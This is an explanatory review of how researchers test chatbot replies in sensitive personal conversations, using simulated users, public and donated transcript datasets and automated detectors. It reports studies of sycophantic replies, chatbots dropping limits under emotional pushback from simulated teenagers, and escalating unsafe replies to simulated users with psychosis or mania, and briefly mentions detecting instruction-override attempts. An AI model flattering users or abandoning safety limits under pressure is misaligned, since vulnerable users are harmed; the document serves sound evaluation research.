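# Evaluating the safety of chatbot replies in sensitive personal conversations: what real user transcripts can and cannot show

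## What is a sensitive conversation, and why study real ones?

A sensitive personal conversation with a chatbot is one in which a bad answer could endanger the user's life, health, safety at home, marriage, savings, legal standing or grasp of reality. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write a fitting reply. Companies, clinicians and academics read the stored text of these conversations, called transcripts or logs, to find out how often the replies are harmful. A transcript is divided into turns, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply.

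Six kinds of sensitive conversation recur in the research. In a crisis, the user is thinking about suicide, has self-harmed or is in immediate danger. Health questions include what a symptom means and how much of a medicine to take. Relationship questions can involve abuse, sometimes before the user has recognized it as abuse. Questions about money and law are sensitive because a mistake can be hard to reverse. The high-stakes questions in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the company's own chatbot, include credit card debt and immigration. Some users describe delusional beliefs, for instance that aircraft are following them, and a chatbot that goes along with the belief may strengthen it. Others grow so attached to the chatbot that it takes the place of people in their lives.

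Organisations define "sensitive conversations" differently, so their figures often count different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not questions about medicine and debt. Anthropic looked for people asking what they should do in their own lives, which made up roughly 6% of conversations. That definition includes many harmless career questions and could miss someone who describes despair without asking for anything. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether a conversation is sensitive. A novelist can discuss suicide at length without being at risk, and real warning signs can be scattered across otherwise ordinary messages, as OpenAI noted in May 2026.

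### Topic, reply and harm

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her partner checks her phone, sulks when she sees friends, and forgot her birthday. She asks whether she should leave him. The chatbot answers that he is manipulating her, that she deserves better, and that she should leave.

The topic is sensitive however the chatbot replies. Counting such conversations gives a prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages with a given feature. The unit matters because one distressed user may send hundreds of messages, so one user in a thousand is very different from one message in a thousand.

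Whether the reply is harmful is a separate question that requires a standard to answer. By most standards this reply is sycophantic because it agrees with the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic uses almost the same example, in which a model agrees that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only one side. But the phone-checking might be part of a pattern of control, in which case a reply urging her to see his point of view could be the dangerous one. A reader who has only the transcript may be unable to tell which situation she is in.

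Whether the woman is harmed depends on what happens to her afterwards. She may ignore the advice, leave and be safer, or leave and regret it. Things may also go badly after a careful and balanced reply, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. To learn about harm, researchers have to measure effects on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants who interacted with a sycophantic model became less willing to take steps to repair conflicts with other people. They also trusted that model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a reply was good. However, the researchers measured what participants intended to do, not whether their relationships broke down.

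Studies often don't distinguish between what a conversation is about, whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and whether the user was harmed. Readers then mistake the share of users who mention suicide for the share who received an unsafe reply, or the share of unsafe replies for the share of users harmed. The test results below are all about the replies.

### Written prompts and simulated users

The simplest way to test chatbot replies is for researchers to write the user's messages themselves. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote 840 short disclosures by hand, adapting two standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. The disclosures covered 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five phrasings for each level. Across eight models, referrals to professional help rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, but the models differed widely in how they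 responded as the symptom got worse. The study aimed to vary severity and keep everything else the same, rather than to imitate real use, and artificial messages work well for that.

But problems may begin only in later turns, which a single message doesn't have. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays a character in a given situation and writes the user's side of the conversation, reacting to the chatbot's replies. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score conversations, usually grades the result in place of a human reader.

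*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) used this arrangement to run 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 18 chatbots. The team reached the chatbots through APIs, the interfaces software developers use, so the results leave out any protections a consumer app adds. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions. An LLM judge applied whichever of 22 safety criteria were relevant.

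In this design, a conversation runs until the chatbot sets a limit, for instance by declining to diagnose the teenager. The researchers then branch the conversation by continuing copies of it with different replies from the teenager. In one copy the teenager accepts the limit, in another they ask again in different words, and in a third they apply emotional pressure. The copies are identical up to that point, so any later difference comes from the teenager's behaviour, apart from chance variation in what the models write.

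Pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice, and the pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly declined to tell a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder, but after more pleading it wrote that they probably did. Mock and colleagues also repeated the tests with a standing instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The rise on substance misuse then shrank to 4.0 points, but the rise on mental health diagnosis was still 9.9.

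The headline failure rate was 43.3% without that instruction and 24.9% with it. Neither figure is the chance that a teenager gets a bad reply. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch, which makes the rate higher than it would be for a single conversation. The clinicians also wrote the scenarios to cover dangerous situations, and the study cannot measure how often real teenagers are in them. OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates on its own test sets do not represent average traffic, because it picks examples that are likely to go wrong.

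*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varies the user more than the situation. Its system, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis.

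The team then went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced the user message before it with a calmer one, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much safer. Nobody could ethically run the whole experiment, including the provocation, on people in a psychotic episode.

The simulated user had instructions to provoke a safety failure, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" for conversations between people and chatbots, which seems too strong. Most people are not trying to make the chatbot fail, so the rate of safety failures in their conversations could well be lower.

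### How lifelike is a simulated user?

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors whether they could imagine a real person sending the simulated messages. Their 488 ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5. They chose "Reads as genuine" for 44% and "Clearly artificial" for 1%. This is good evidence that individual messages are plausible. But each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time, in random order, with no real messages mixed in. A simulated user who gives in too quickly or makes the same point five times could easily pass that test.

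For SAFE-Teen, four clinicians read ten whole conversations, half of them generated with the simulator the team later used. They rated that simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked the messages. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test that also relies on simulated users, raises a more basic problem with such ratings, which is that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation should resemble. Clinicians may know therapy sessions best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

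Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is a harder test, and simulators do worse on it. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations, identified each user's goal, and had language models pursue the same goals as simulated users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while models that were only prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more, which makes them easier to serve than real people. Only 62 of the real conversations were about mental health.

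Users simulated by more recent models still differ from real ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro put far more of their request into the first message than real users do, and repeat themselves more. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 human participants on service tasks and finds that the simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration.

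Evidence on distressed users is thinner. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) studied simulators of depressed patients that other teams had built to train counsellors. The simulated patients began to move on from their problems at around the third turn. In the human conversations, some of which were acted, more than 40% of patients were still stuck in their problems throughout the first 16 turns. Simulated patients who recover so fast would be an easy test for a chatbot whose replies get worse the longer a user stays miserable.

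*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared its simulated patients with real users of a mental health chatbot and found substantial overlap in their language. The test covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, but the 50 real conversations contained none of these because the original studies had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of only the simulated conversations that don't involve these risks.

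*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' next messages with simulated ones in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. In each conversation, the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, built on a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief of the user it was simulating. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real gap between the two rates, but all three pushed back too often overall.

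None of this overturns the SAFE-Teen result, because Mock and colleagues assigned the pushback instead of waiting for it to occur. But the overall effect depends on how often teenagers push back, and that rate has to come from real teenagers. Suppose they push back against a limit about one time in five, as often as WildChat users did against a clear challenge. The simulation's 12-point rise among those who push back then adds 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points, across all the conversations in which the chatbot sets a limit. If half of them push back, it adds 6 points.

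### What real conversations add

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared written safety tests with real use of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the team work for the company that makes Ash. They ran four published tests on Ash and six general-purpose models, then examined 20,000 real Ash conversations from September and December 2025. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

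The real users often expressed risk indirectly and in their own terms. One had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was. When later messages used only the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag them. A clinician writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a code.

Clinicians also used the sample to estimate how often suicidal thoughts or self-harm come up in real conversations, which simulated conversations cannot show. They read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000 and found one or both in six (1.0%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 2.2%, and the estimate applies only to people who had chosen a mental health app.

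Researchers have less control when they study real conversations. People who ask about their partner may differ from one chatbot to another in age, how much trouble they are in and how they tell the story. A lower rate of bad replies may therefore mean a better model or easier questions. Researchers can recover some control through replay, in which they give several models the start of the same recorded conversation and judge what each one writes next. However, the recorded user cannot respond to the new reply.

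## Where do the transcripts come from, and whose are missing?

Usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot have a copy of a conversation. Outside researchers can offer people a free chatbot in exchange for permission to publish what they write, collect conversations that users have posted online, or ask users to donate their chat history. Companies can also study their own logs. None of these methods gives outsiders a random sample of what people say to chatbots, so the conversations in any dataset may differ systematically from the rest. This selection bias can make chatbots look more or less harmful than they are.

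### Free access in exchange for consent

The largest public conversation dataset is WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. In April 2023, Ai2 opened two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and neither required an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that visitors had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. The first release contains about 1.04 million conversations from the chatbots' first year, averaging 2.54 turns each.

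A second release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 31, 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that its public version has only 3.2 million conversations because Ai2 removed another 1.54 million as toxic. In WildChat, a whole conversation counts as toxic if even one turn is flagged. One of the two automatic filters is OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags self-harm as well as hate and sexual content. The public version has therefore probably lost many conversations in which users talked about hurting themselves, and a count of such conversations based on it would be too low. The public version also contains about 331,000 duplicates, and about 759,000 of the remaining conversations are already in the first release, so researchers can't simply add the two releases together.

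Ai2 says its service mostly attracted developers and other people in IT. Gupta and colleagues add that free, anonymous access may also have drawn people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to test the model's limits. These are guesses, since WildChat has no data on users' age, income or occupation.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with logs from Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot for the general public. Among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, creative writing 21.6% and 3.5%, and health and medicine 4.7% and 6.5%. WildChat's technical user base makes sensitive subjects a smaller share of conversations, so a prevalence measured there will tend to underestimate the general public's. This doesn't necessarily distort the share of bad replies among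 the health questions.

In WildChat-4.8M, 39% of conversations open with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent the messages rather than people typing. The most common of these openings, found in about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a character in a gaming group. Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024 because this traffic surged afterwards. Including it would further lower the prevalence of most sensitive subjects.

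Anonymity probably pushes the count up. Ai2 warns that people may have conversations on its service that they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Some of these will be sincere confessions, which are a reason to study the data, but others are tests of the model or sexual content. Gupta and colleagues classified 10% of the first release's English conversations as sexually explicit and 34% as requests for fiction. A crude detector could easily mistake a test prompt about suicide, or a story with a suicidal character, for a person in crisis.

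Only 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. A few distressed users, or a few who like testing safety filters, could change a figure for suicidal conversations just as much.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is an older dataset of the same type. It contains one million conversations from April to August 2023, averaging 2.02 turns, with 25 models, most of them long obsolete. The conversations come from a demonstration page for a model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this comparison format changes what people write. People have more reason to visit Chatbot Arena to try to make a chatbot fail than to get advice about an abusive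 partner, so I expect the dataset to contain many test prompts and few sincere crises.

### Share links

ChatGPT, Claude and most of their competitors let users turn a conversation into a public web page. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of websites, for web addresses in the format that each chatbot uses for shared conversations. An automated browser then opened the pages and saved the text. The dataset has 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, of which 102,740 are from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude. The Washington Post gathered shared ChatGPT conversations in much the same way for its own analysis.

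ShareTrawl searches more of the web, including Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and public articles on the Chinese app WeChat. By September 9, 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, and its maintainers update it weekly. About 31% of its links came from ShareChat's list.

| Dataset | Size | Period | Platforms | Consent | Metadata | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations, 2.54 turns on average | April 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Ai2's own service | Users agree twice before chatting | Time, model, language, country, state, hashed IP address, request headers, moderation flags | Public |
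| WildChat-4.8M | 3.2 million conversations, 1.61 turns on average | April 2023 to July 2025 | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on Ai2's own service | As above | As above | Public, without the 1.54 million toxic conversations |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations, 2.02 turns on average | April to August 2023 | 25 models on the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena | Through the website's terms of use | Model, language, moderation flags | Public after accepting a licence |
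| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations, 4.62 turns on average | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude | Users made a public link but did not agree to research | Varies: message times for ChatGPT and Grok, cited sources for Perplexity and Grok | Public, for non-commercial research |
| ShareTrawl | 244,484 conversations | 2022 to September 2026 | The same five, plus Manus, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi | As for ShareChat, with removal on request | Link, where it turned up, date and model if known, language, harm labels | Maintainers approve each request by hand |

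Shared conversations took place in the real products, and the users were not writing for researchers. These conversations are also longer than WildChat's. But a conversation is included only if the user chose to share it and the link then appeared somewhere public, so one shared privately with a sister or a therapist will normally be missing.

ShareTrawl's maintainers warn that people share "what is interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". People also hold back what embarrasses them, which may be why OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat, compared with the 6.05% WildChat's creators reported for their data using the same tool.

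Few people will publish a conversation about their own suicidal thoughts, so shared links probably understate how often such conversations happen. Shocking replies may be over-represented among the conversations that are shared. Suppose that 2% of crisis conversations contain a bad reply, and that users are five times as likely to share those as the others. The bad ones will then make up (5 × 0.02) / (5 × 0.02 + 0.98), or 9.3%, of the shared crisis conversations. If shame instead makes users half as likely to share them, the figure is 1.0%. Researchers can't determine from the shared conversations which assumption is closer to the truth.

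The mix of platforms in a dataset can also change its results. An LLM judge flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations in ShareTrawl as harmful and 4.1% of ChatGPT conversations. Grok makes up about 10% of ShareChat and 33% of ShareTrawl. At those rates, a dataset that was 10% Grok and 90% ChatGPT would have about 5% of its conversations flagged, and one that was 33% Grok and 67% ChatGPT would have about 6%, even though neither chatbot had changed. Most of the flags have little to do with personal crises. Of the 14,998 flagged conversations, 12,564 were labeled "misinformation" and 783 "self-harm".

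### Data donation

A donated history can show how one person used a chatbot over months or years. ChatGPT lets users export their data, and European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect the histories of 300 users. The files include the time of each message, the model that replied and, if the user agrees, their ratings of the replies. The researchers also surveyed the donors about their demographics and why they used chatbots, which isn't possible with WildChat because its users are anonymous.

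For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. The histories contain 202,590 conversations, about 162 per person, from December 2022 to February 2026. The participants all came from Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks, so they don't represent the populations of their countries.

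Many people who could donate their transcripts do not. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a study that recruited 2,884 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated their chat history.

Donors also differ from other users in ways that could distort estimates of harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who donated their logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with survey participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single and to disclose personal matters to the chatbot. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, which would make distress look too common. The most intensive users were also less likely to donate, which would hide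 some of the people most at risk of depending on the chatbot.

The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which uses survey answers to estimate each person's chance of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction depends on assumptions about why people donate, and it was possible only because the researchers had data on the people who declined. WildChat has no such data on visitors who saw the consent notice and left.

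Donors can also hold back part of their history. The Character.AI participants could redact messages before uploading them, and an export from any service contains only what the user has kept. I'd guess deletion lowers harm estimates, since people have more reason to delete painful conversations than dull ones. People who have died or are too ill cannot donate.

Researchers can instead ask users who had bad experiences to donate their transcripts, as a Stanford team did with people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Researchers can use these transcripts to learn what harmful conversations look like, but not how common they are.

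### Company logs

A company can sample its users at random and see conversations that users would not share or donate. Using Microsoft's data, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 1,000 Copilot conversations a day between April and September 2024. They also selected 11,905 users, with roughly equal numbers at each level of activity, and analysed their conversations by computer, starting with the earliest they could find. They could follow these users through account logins and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser.

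The Copilot data covers only the English-language interface. Any company's logs also exclude what users do after they move to a competitor, for instance because a companion app more readily plays the role of a lover. One chatbot may show a low rate of emotional dependence partly because the dependent users are using other chatbots.

Microsoft cannot release the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the results against them. To protect privacy, Hicke and Tomlinson reported only averages that each covered more than 200 users. This rule is sensible, but a problem that affected 50 people in the sample would not get its own figure.

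Companies also decide what to publish. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic conversations, although plenty of evidence shows that users have them. They acknowledge that the companies may have put these conversations in a broader category such as content creation. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer low figures for harm, so I trust their numbers more when they also publish how they defined and counted the cases.

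### What the records leave out

Even if the data included the right people, parts of their conversations would be missing. More than half of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M have only one turn. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations, concerning replies became more common as the conversation went on. If the same is true of real conversations, a dataset of mostly single-turn conversations will make chatbots look safer than they are.

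WildChat also lacks ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives the model before the user's first message, because Ai2 reached the models through OpenAI's API instead of ChatGPT's website. Ai2 noticed that GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 on Ai2's service but gave the right version on ChatGPT's website, and suspects that a system prompt made the difference. If hidden instructions can change how a model identifies itself, they can also change how it replies to a suicidal user. WildChat would overstate ChatGPT's failures if those instructions made the product safer.

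Many chatbots now carry information from earlier conversations into new ones, so a chatbot could bring up a user's delusion weeks after the user first described it. WildChat's service had no such memory, so its replies may instead look better than those of a product that does. Shared conversations do come from the real products, but the saved page doesn't show what information the chatbot had from earlier conversations, so a reader may be unable to find the cause of a strange reply.

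The age of the transcripts is a simpler problem. About 90% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M are with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, and collection stopped before OpenAI released GPT-5. If newer models handle crises better, this data overstates how often today's chatbots give unsafe replies. ShareTrawl is more current, with 104,778 conversations dated 2026, though some may be older because it uses the capture date when the conversation's date is unknown.

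Researchers then remove more conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat's first release, dropped those that consisted of an immediate refusal or had adversarial or explicit content, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions made sense for a study of failures in ordinary use, but they would be a mistake in a study of crises, because a flat refusal can be the wrong reply to someone asking for help.

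### Following one person across conversations

A growing dependence on a chatbot may not show in any single conversation. Detecting it requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person, which is hard with public datasets. ShareChat counts users only for Perplexity. WildChat provides a hashed IP address, a code that is always the same for a given internet connection's address, so researchers can link conversations without seeing the address itself.

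But people use more than one connection. Someone who writes from home, a café and the library looks like three users. Suppose 1,000 people each appear under three addresses, and ten of them mention suicide in one conversation each. The true prevalence is 1% of people, but counting addresses gives ten out of 3,000, or 0.33%. Shared addresses have the opposite effect, because a whole student dormitory may look like one user, who is counted as in crisis if any one student is.

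Researchers have handled this in quite different ways:

- Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, combined the hashed address with two request headers, which are details that a browser sends to a website. These two give the user's preferred languages and the type of browser and device. This can separate two people in one household, but it also splits one person's phone from their laptop. After filtering, they had 25,357 users with about seven conversations each.
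- Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state if they had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also links conversations when one person seems to be behind several addresses. This works for people who keep revising the same story. It would probably miss someone who describes the same unhappy marriage in new words every week.
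- Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked shared, including any with more than 161 conversations. This took out 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations. Some of the heaviest individual users may have gone with them. The remaining addresses had an average of 1.4 conversations each, which is too few to follow anybody for long.

WildChat records a country and state for each conversation, so *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) could pick out 37,845 Australian conversations.

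Copilot users as a group moved towards longer conversations and more complex tasks during 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that they had changed very little. Most of the shift came from new users with different habits. The same could be true of distress. If conversations about loneliness became more common in WildChat, a researcher who couldn't follow individual users could not tell whether people were getting lonelier as they used the chatbot or whether lonelier people had started using it.

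### Combining two datasets

Using several datasets helps researchers check whether a finding holds in more than one, but the datasets first have to be compatible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) combined ShareChat with WildChat-4.8M to study when users question a chatbot's answer. The study kept only English exchanges from ShareChat and left out Claude conversations because their format was incompatible. From WildChat, it kept only English conversations from the United States.

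They also needed a user message directly after each reply, to see how the user reacted. This excluded every single-turn conversation and the last reply of every other conversation. They kept 44,847 conversations from ShareChat and 53,160 from WildChat, the latter being less than 2% of WildChat-4.8M. The ShareChat conversations averaged 6.9 replies that the user answered, and the WildChat ones 3.3.

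These choices were reasonable for Biswas and Lin's question. A study of harm that made the same choices would discard the chatbot's final reply, which may be the advice the user acted on.

One of their results also went in opposite directions for ShareChat and WildChat users. When a reply showed a record of the model's reasoning, ShareChat users leaned towards disputing the answer over asking for evidence, while WildChat users leaned towards asking for evidence. The two groups differ in how their conversations were collected, where they live, which models they used and what the records preserve, so the data can't be used to tell which of these differences is responsible.

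## How are sensitive conversations found and counted?

Researchers can't read a million transcripts, so they use software to pick out the ones that may involve a crisis, a delusion or an abusive partner. They use three numbers to measure how well a detector works. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant conversations that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of irrelevant conversations that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and a detector flags 8 of them along with 24 others. Its sensitivity is 8/10 (80%), its specificity is 966/990 (97.6%) and its precision is 8/32 (25%).

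Whether a flagged conversation is a true positive depends on what the study is looking for. Someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend is having a sensitive conversation but is not in crisis themselves. Flagging that conversation would be correct in a study of how chatbots discuss suicide but a false positive in a study of users at risk.

### Keywords and moderation tools

The simplest way to find sensitive conversations is to search for keywords. This takes very little computation, and anyone can repeat the search. But it misses people who misspell the keywords or avoid them, for instance by writing "unalive" when they mean suicide. It also picks up crime novels, history essays and pasted song lyrics that contain the same words.

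Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured how often keyword matches are wrong, though they searched for hostility towards chatbots rather than distress. They ran eight lists of word patterns over 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and had an LLM judge check a sample of the matches. Precision was 82.4% for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for identity-based hate. Attempts to override instructions tend to use stock phrases that have few other uses. Offensive words also appear in stories, quotations and translation requests, and words about death and self-harm probably do too.

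Rules meant to reduce false matches can also discard real ones. In messages of more than 800 characters, Zeng and colleagues ignored most matches outside the first 400 and last 200 characters, because text in the middle is often pasted from elsewhere. This removed 21.5% to 24.9% of matches in four categories. In a study of distress, the same rule could miss a user who mentions suicide halfway through a long message about their week.

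Moderation classifiers, like the OpenAI tool whose flags come with LMSYS-Chat-1M, are trained to sort text into categories, so they don't depend on exact words. But OpenAI's harassment and hate categories flagged only 3,240 of the 31,755 user turns that matched the hostility lists. Agreement between the two methods beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 turns that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate. Just 18 were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to produce offensive material.

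The moderation tool detected the subject of the text but not the user's purpose. A search for self-harm would have the same problem with the many fiction requests that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses of general-purpose safety classifiers. The classifiers often treat a past episode, or someone else's, as a present intention, and they can miss early or indirect signs of risk. The team works for Sword Health, which has built its own classifier for mental health conversations.

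Moderation tools are also poor at distinguishing degrees of risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four risk levels. The lowest included worry about another person, and the highest included a past or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, but it put too many posts in the top level, so a researcher who used its scores to count emergencies would overcount them.

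The share of crisis messages a moderation tool misses depends heavily on the test. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, used language models to write 900 crisis messages and 900 ordinary health messages, which two clinicians then labelled. OpenAI's tool flagged 41.9% of the crisis messages, while a filter from Verily, which employs all but one of the researchers, flagged 99.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because its tool doesn't cover all the kinds of crisis in the test, which included neglect and psychosis. OpenAI's tool flagged 88.2% of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA safety dataset.

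Even the 99.0% may not hold for real users. In Nelson and colleagues' simulated data, 91.1% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the ordinary messages were about topics like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On the NVIDIA messages, the Verily filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%.

### Embeddings and LLM judges

A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A message about not wanting to wake up tomorrow can therefore get a list similar to that of a message that mentions suicide outright, even if the two share no words. Researchers can look for messages whose lists are similar to those of known examples, or train a classifier on the lists.

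The safety classifier in Ash, the mental health app, uses an embedding model trained on real use to flag anything that might be relevant, which a slower language model then checks. The classifier still missed the user with the private code, whose later messages contained nothing recognisably about self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report that the chatbot itself recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources. This was presumably because it could draw on the user's earlier explanation. Embeddings probably don't solve the fiction problem either, since a character's farewell letter means much the same as a real one.

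An LLM judge can read the whole conversation and follow written instructions about what to count. In the Ash study, these instructions run to several pages. They exclude exaggeration, suicidal thoughts that are clearly in the past, fear of dying from an illness, worries about a child's safety, and urges to self-harm that the user is resisting with coping strategies. A researcher who wanted to count every user with such urges would need different instructions and would get a higher number from the same transcripts.

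Krishnan and colleagues found that the wording of the definitions matters a lot. They scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect and all four levels of risk count equally. The best moderation tool scored 0.395, and a language model given a psychiatrist's definitions scored 0.562. The psychiatrist who wrote those definitions also labelled the Reddit posts, which may have helped the model agree with the labels. Asking the model to reason step by step worsened its results on those posts but improved them on a set of short statements written by clinicians.

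LLM judges can also mistake a practical request for a disclosure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses a language model to label conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan as "asking", "doing" or "expressing". The model identified 78% of the conversations that human readers labelled "expressing", but the human readers agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressing" labels. Many of the conversations it mislabelled were requests for information or help in which the user also revealed something personal.

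That study is one of the few to check conversations in several languages, but its human readers relied on English translations of the Urdu and Portuguese ones and could have missed any hint or euphemism lost in translation. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages. Zeng and colleagues also used English word lists, so they left out more than 220,000 LMSYS conversations. A detector's English results are weak evidence of how many crises it would miss in Urdu.

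Privacy also limits the choice of judge. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's relationships with AI companions, used three open models because its transcripts could not be sent to a commercial one. Each model received seven labelled examples from other users, so that it could not score well just by having seen the same person's messages.

### Combining detectors

Running a strong LLM judge on every conversation is expensive, so many studies first use a cheaper detector and send the judge only the conversations it flags. The judge can't recover relevant conversations that the detector missed. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own users, the screening model kept 90% of the relevant conversations. If a judge then identified 90% of those, the two steps together would find 81% of the relevant conversations.

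A second check can remove most false alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues) reports that adding a second check raised specificity on NVIDIA's safety data from 90.0% to 98.4%, while sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. If 1% of messages were true cases, precision would rise from about 8% to about 36%.

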